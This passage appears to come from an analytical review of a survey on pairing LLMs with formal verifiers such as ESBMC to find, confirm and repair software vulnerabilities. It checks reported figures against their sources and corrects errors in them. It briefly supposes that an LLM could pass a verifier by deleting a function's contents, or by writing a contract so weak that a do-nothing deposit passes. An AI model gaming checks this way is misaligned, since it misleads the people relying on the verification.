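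Progress in the models themselves also seems to matter more than Rieck suggests. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches may have differed in other ways, but a change of tools alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

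Finding vulnerabilities also takes less expertise than it used to. Otto (2026), in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, describes how a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw, in six hours, in a WordPress plugin used by more than 40,000 websites.

### Confirmation by running and by proof

Large numbers of reports are useful only if someone can tell which are real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received so many invented reports that on 1 February 2026 the project ended its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting flaws. One report described a crash in a function that did not exist. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the quality has since improved greatly, but each report still takes hours or days to assess. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need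 more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

The usual way to check a finding is to reproduce it. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a system proved a vulnerability by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. The organisers provided harnesses that fed these inputs to the program. Testers also commonly compile a program with sanitizers, extra checks that stop it when, for example, it writes outside an array. For Mythos Preview's findings, Anthropic or one of the security firms reproduced the problem, then reassessed its severity.

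One of CASTLE's programs asks for a username and stores it in an array of 12 characters without checking the length. If a tester enters a 40-character name and a sanitizer reports a write outside the array, the flaw is certainly there. This is better evidence than a verifier's counterexample, which comes from a model of the program.

Now suppose a developer limits the input to 11 characters, which leaves room for the zero that ends a string in C. The long name no longer causes a failure, but that test doesn't show whether other names are safe, and even a million successful tests would leave some names untried. A complete proof on an accurate model would establish that no username can make the program write outside the array.

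Running the program also has practical limits, because someone has to build it and supply a realistic harness, and some flaws cause no crash. For example, Mythos Preview found a vulnerability in the cryptography library wolfSSL that let attackers forge certificates and so impersonate a bank's website. A tester can confirm such a flaw by checking that the library accepts a forged certificate, but someone trying to prove that no forgery is possible would first have to specify exactly which certificates the library should accept.

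The survey's main reason for pairing LLMs with formal tools is that a counterexample can confirm a flaw the model has flagged. A test run often does this with less effort, and it works in languages that have no good verifier. Proof has a clearer advantage over testing when someone needs to know that a flaw is absent, for instance after a repair or in code where a single missed error would do serious damage.

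Neither method determines how serious a flaw is. Reviewers confirmed 1,587 real vulnerabilities in the Glasswing findings, but only 1,094 of them deserved the high or critical rating the model had given them. Stenberg also says that AI is very good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether they affect security.

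## Combining the two: the model proposes, the verifier checks

Proving that a flaw is absent takes a lot of human work, because someone has to write down what must be true of the program, and often the loop invariants as well. Tihanyi and colleagues argue that LLMs can do much of this writing, an approach they sum up as "LLM proposes, and formal tools dispose". An LLM produces a candidate within seconds, and the verifier rejects it if it is wrong.

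The argument works best for loop invariants, because a verifier can check an invariant against the program. It is weaker for properties, because the verifier checks the program against the property and has nothing to compare the property with if the LLM writes the wrong one.

### Loop invariants

In *LLM-Generated Invariants for Bounded Model Checking Without Loop Unrolling*, Pirzada, Bhayat and colleagues (2024) changed ESBMC so that it no longer unrolls loops. GPT-3.5 suggests invariants for a loop, and the automatic theorem prover Vampire tries to prove each one. ESBMC discards the invariants that Vampire can't prove and replaces the loop with the others, plus the fact that the loop condition is false after the loop ends.

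One of their examples is this program:

```c
int x = 0, y = 50;
while (x < 100) {
    x = x + 1;
    if (x > 50) y = y + 1;
}
assert(y == 100);
```

ChatGPT suggested two invariants:

- 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 100
- either *x* ≤ 50 and *y* = 50, or *x* > 50 and *y* = *x*

When the loop ends, *x* is at least 100. The first invariant then gives *x* = 100, and the second gives *y* = *x*, so *y* is 100 as required.

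The proof would fail with only the first invariant. That invariant is true but does not constrain *y*, so the solver could choose *y* = 7 and produce a counterexample that matches no real run. Pirzada and colleagues therefore use the method only to prove programs correct. The survey's claim that a counterexample confirms a bug does not apply to this method.

They tested six versions of the method, with different prompts and with or without a filter for badly formed invariants, on 133 C programs. Each program had one loop and at most 53 lines.

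| Tool | Programs verified |
|---|---|
| ESBMC, copying out loops | 16 |
| ESBMC, k-induction | 46 |
| VeriAbs | 73 |
| ESBMC with GPT-3.5, best single version | 79 |
| ESBMC with GPT-3.5, all six versions together | 101 |
| SeaHorn | 115 |

Pirzada and colleagues compare the figure of 101 with the other tools' results, but a user would have to run all six versions to match it. Either way, the LLM greatly improved ESBMC, but the combination did not beat SeaHorn, which computes invariants without an LLM.

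LLMs may help more when the invariant has an unusual form. In another example, a program sets each cell of an array to the cell's index, and the task is to prove that some cell contains 500. ChatGPT immediately suggested the right invariant, that every cell filled so far contains its index, and Vampire proved it. Leading verifiers, including VeriAbs, could not prove the program correct. Vampire cannot reason about fixed-width integers, which limits the method's use against integer overflow.

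LEMUR, which Haoze Wu, Clark Barrett and Nina Narodytska introduced in 2023, works with unmodified verifiers. To prove a property *p*, it asks GPT-4 for a helpful statement *q* about the program, then gives the verifier two tasks:

- prove *p*, assuming *q*
- prove *q*

If both succeed, *p* is true without any assumption. The second task fails if *q* is false, and the first fails if *q* is true but too weak. LEMUR can then ask the model to repair *q* and try again.

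According to the survey, LEMUR's inventors proved that these rules are sound, meaning that LEMUR never accepts a false property if the underlying verifier is sound. A bad guess can therefore waste time but cannot lead to a false proof. The theorem does not guarantee that LEMUR will find a proof, or that *p* was the right property to prove. Dantas and colleagues report that LEMUR solved 25 of 47 hard tasks, while ESBMC alone solved one.

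In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) tested how often GPT-4o can find a working loop invariant. They gave it 50 attempts at each of 210 problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt worked. GPT-4o solved 40% with a plain prompt, 49% with general instructions, 76% with worked examples, and 78% with both instructions and examples. The rates might be lower on a fresh set of problems, because an earlier study had already found a working invariant for each of the 210.

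Akhond and colleagues also returned the failed invariants to the models with the solver's explanation of the errors. The models repaired at most 16% of the invariants. This is a problem for the hybrid approach, which depends on the LLM using the verifier's feedback well.

The type of feedback may partly explain the result. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with *a* = 0 and adds or subtracts one on each of *m* passes. The task is to prove that *a* ends between −*m* and *m*. The loop counter *j* starts at 1, and GPT-4o correctly suggested that *a* stays between −(*j* − 1) and *j* − 1. But it left out the limit *j* ≤ *m* + 1, so the solver could not rule out any final value of *j* above *m*.

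When the researchers told the model only that its invariants were correct but insufficient, it replaced the good invariant with one that did not stay true through each pass of the loop. Their tool, LORIS, instead asks the model to write out its proof. LORIS then uses a second prompt to turn the steps into logical formulas, and a solver checks each one. The solver rejected the step from *j* > *m* to *j* = *m* + 1. After LORIS reported this, the model added the missing limit.

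With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs, and 47 of another 50 with harder arithmetic. Li and colleagues used a newer model than Akhond and colleagues did and tested it on different problems, so better feedback may account for only part of the difference in results.

Much smaller models can also learn the task. In *Learning from Mutants*, King and Koutavas (2026) damaged correct invariants and trained models on each damaged version, the verifier's error message and the original. They tested the models on 472 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The share of programs verified on the first attempt rose from 8.1% to 50.8% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 9.3% to 53.6% for Qwen3.5-4B. Both models can run on an ordinary computer, so a company can use them without sending its code to anyone else.

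In all these experiments, the researchers gave the model the property to prove. It never had to decide what was worth checking.

### Properties and models of programs

PropertyGPT uses GPT-4 to write properties for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. According to Tihanyi and colleagues, it recovered 80% of a set of reference properties and found 12 previously unknown flaws that earned bug bounties. The bounties are good evidence that some of its properties were useful. The 80% figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many generated properties were wrong or trivial, and reviewers would have to remove those. In the survey's other example, CryptoFormalEval, an LLM works with a theorem prover over several rounds to look for flaws in cryptographic protocols. The survey gives no success rate for it.

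An LLM can also write the model of the program that the verifier analyses. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *What You "Code" Is What We "Prove"*, applied this to 1,050 Android apps that communicate with Bluetooth devices. Their system extracts the relevant code from each app, and an LLM translates it into the language of ProVerif, a tool that checks communication protocols. ProVerif then checks for encryption, authentication, and random values that stop an attacker from replaying old messages. Only 10.2% of the apps had all three, and 53.9% had none. One app for smart lights encrypted its messages using the device's address, which the device broadcasts openly.

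ProVerif checks the LLM's translation of the app, not the app itself. If the LLM omits an encryption step, ProVerif will report a flaw that the app does not have, and if the LLM adds one that the app lacks, ProVerif will miss a real flaw. To guard against this, Yan and colleagues checked results by hand and carried out attacks on real devices.

### Repairing code with ESBMC-AI

ESBMC-AI divides the work of repair in the same way. ESBMC checks a C program, and if it finds a violation, the system sends an LLM the code, the violated property and the counterexample. The LLM proposes a new version, ESBMC checks it, and the cycle can repeat. Experts wrote a separate prompt for each type of flaw, because a general request to fix the code gave much worse results.

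Tihanyi and colleagues illustrate the system in *A New Era in Software Security* with a program that sets *x* = 77, *y* = *x*³ = 456,533 and *z* = *y*². GPT-3.5 found nothing wrong. Asked directly about overflow, it calculated *z* as 208,598,234,889 and said that this fits in a 32-bit integer. The paper calls the multiplication correct, but the true value is

456,533² = 208,422,380,089.

Either number is about 97 times the limit of 2,147,483,647, so the overflow is real. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 the violation that ESBMC had found. GPT-3.5 then changed *y* and *z* to a 64-bit type, and the new version passed.

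In a second example, the name of a function misled the LLM. The function is called MD5, after an outdated method of scrambling data, but it does only simple arithmetic. The result overflows, so the program prints −671,079,136 instead of 3,623,888,160. The LLM warned that MD5 is insecure and that the program contained a password, but missed the overflow even after ten attempts. ESBMC found it because function names do not affect its analysis.

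For the evaluation, the researchers classified 50,000 programs from the FormAI dataset with ESBMC, and 31,801 failed verification. The survey says that all 50,000 contained vulnerabilities, which is wrong. The researchers then checked GPT-4o's repairs of 1,337 programs by hand. These are the results after one attempt:

| Type of flaw | Programs | Successful repairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index below the lower bound | 182 | 174 | 96% |
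| Buffer overflow when reading a file (fscanf) | 241 | 220 | 91% |
| Buffer overflow when reading input (scanf) | 175 | 160 | 91% |
| Division by zero | 133 | 115 | 86% |
| Use of a null pointer | 229 | 184 | 80% |
| Overflow in addition | 73 | 52 | 71% |
| Memory never released | 187 | 91 | 49% |
| Array index above the upper bound | 117 | 48 | 41% |

These rates come from the paper's counts, which do not match the slightly lower percentages it prints for scanf and addition. Overall, 1,044 of the 1,337 repairs succeeded, or 78%.

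The failures with upper bounds show why the second check is useful. GPT-4o often just increased a number by one. In one program, the violated condition was that the number of bytes received must be below 80. GPT-4o's "repair" changed 80 to 81, but the program could still violate the condition, so ESBMC rejected the change.

The researchers also report that LLMs fixed 31–37% of flaws without the counterexample, compared with 80–90% with it. They do not say which programs this comparison covered, and three of the eight types in the table fall below 80%. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that precise information about a flaw helps the LLM repair it. The comparison does not show that this information has to come from a formal verifier, because the researchers did not test a sanitizer, which also reports the line and the type of error.

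### Did the loop fix everything, and prove it?

According to the survey, the LLM fixed a significant portion of the bugs on the first attempt, and the rest were "eventually resolved through iterative prompting". The ESBMC-AI paper does not support the second claim. It gives results after the first attempt for only one of the eight bug types, overflow in addition, where repairing one overflow often exposed another. A second attempt raised the success rate for that type to 88%, leaving about nine of the 73 programs unrepaired.

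The survey also states that formal analysis "guarantees the fix's correctness", but in the experiment the check on the repairs was much weaker than the one used to classify the programs. ESBMC had up to 500 seconds per program and no fixed bound on loop unrolling when it classified the programs, but when it checked the repairs it had ten seconds and unrolled each loop only once. A repair could therefore pass because the flaw lay beyond the bound.

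Even an unlimited check would not show that the program still does its job. An LLM could remove every memory error from a function by deleting its contents, and ESBMC would find no errors. People therefore judged whether each repair preserved the program's behaviour. Tihanyi and colleagues say in the published paper that at least three experts verified each patch, but in an earlier preprint they said at least one. The high success rates are thus evidence for a system that includes human reviewers.

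A later survey by Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues is more careful. They write that a repair that passes the verifier is guaranteed only to satisfy the property checked, and may not be correct in every intended respect. But they also give ESBMC-AI a repair rate of about 41% for deadlocks and data races, which are flaws in concurrent programs. That figure is probably mislabelled, because the table above has no such category and lists 41% for array upper bounds. They also state in a chart caption that the source gives no rate for concurrency flaws.

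### Properties that are true but useless

A more detailed property can rule out a repair that simply deletes code. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (Huang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a bank account. The contract for its deposit function requires the amount to be positive and the balance to rise by that amount. The prover therefore rejects a repair that deletes the line that adds the money.

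Now suppose that an LLM writes the contract too, and requires only that the balance not fall. A deposit function that does nothing satisfies this contract, so the proof is valid even though the customer's money disappears. The LLM could also make the contract too strict. If the bank charges a fee on deposits, requiring the balance to rise by the full amount will produce a false alarm.

The survey says that combining LLMs with formal checks "ensures that only valid, useful properties are utilized". This is too strong, because a formal tool can establish that a property is well formed and that the program satisfies it, but not that the property is useful.

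Supporters of hybrids can reasonably reply that many serious flaws fall under ESBMC's default checks and need no specially written property, so the LLM only needs to supply invariants and repairs. Experts can also write a few security properties once and apply them to many programs, as Yan and colleagues did with their three protections. When a program does need its own contract, a person can often read the contract faster than the code.

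Huang and colleagues accept that a proof is only as good as the contract and the prover, but they still consider it much more credible than testing. A repair can pass a set of tests by treating those particular inputs as special cases. In their study, they randomly assigned programmers to fix faulty programs with or without access to LLMs, and a prover checked the fixes against contracts already in the code.

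There is still little evidence from industry. Dantas and colleagues claim that the first industrial use of a system integrating AI agents with model checking was in NVIDIA's OpenSMA project. They cite a code change from late April 2026 in which Cordeiro added ESBMC harnesses. The change is evidence of when the work began, but not of how well the system performs.

SpecVerify is a project between the University of Manchester and the defence company Lockheed Martin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated written requirements for nine systems into formal properties, and ESBMC checked them. SpecVerify's accuracy was 46.5%, similar to that of NASA's tool CoCoSim, and it produced fewer false positives. Dantas and colleagues call this an initial feasibility demonstration. They say a production-ready system would need people to review the LLM's specifications before the verifier uses them.
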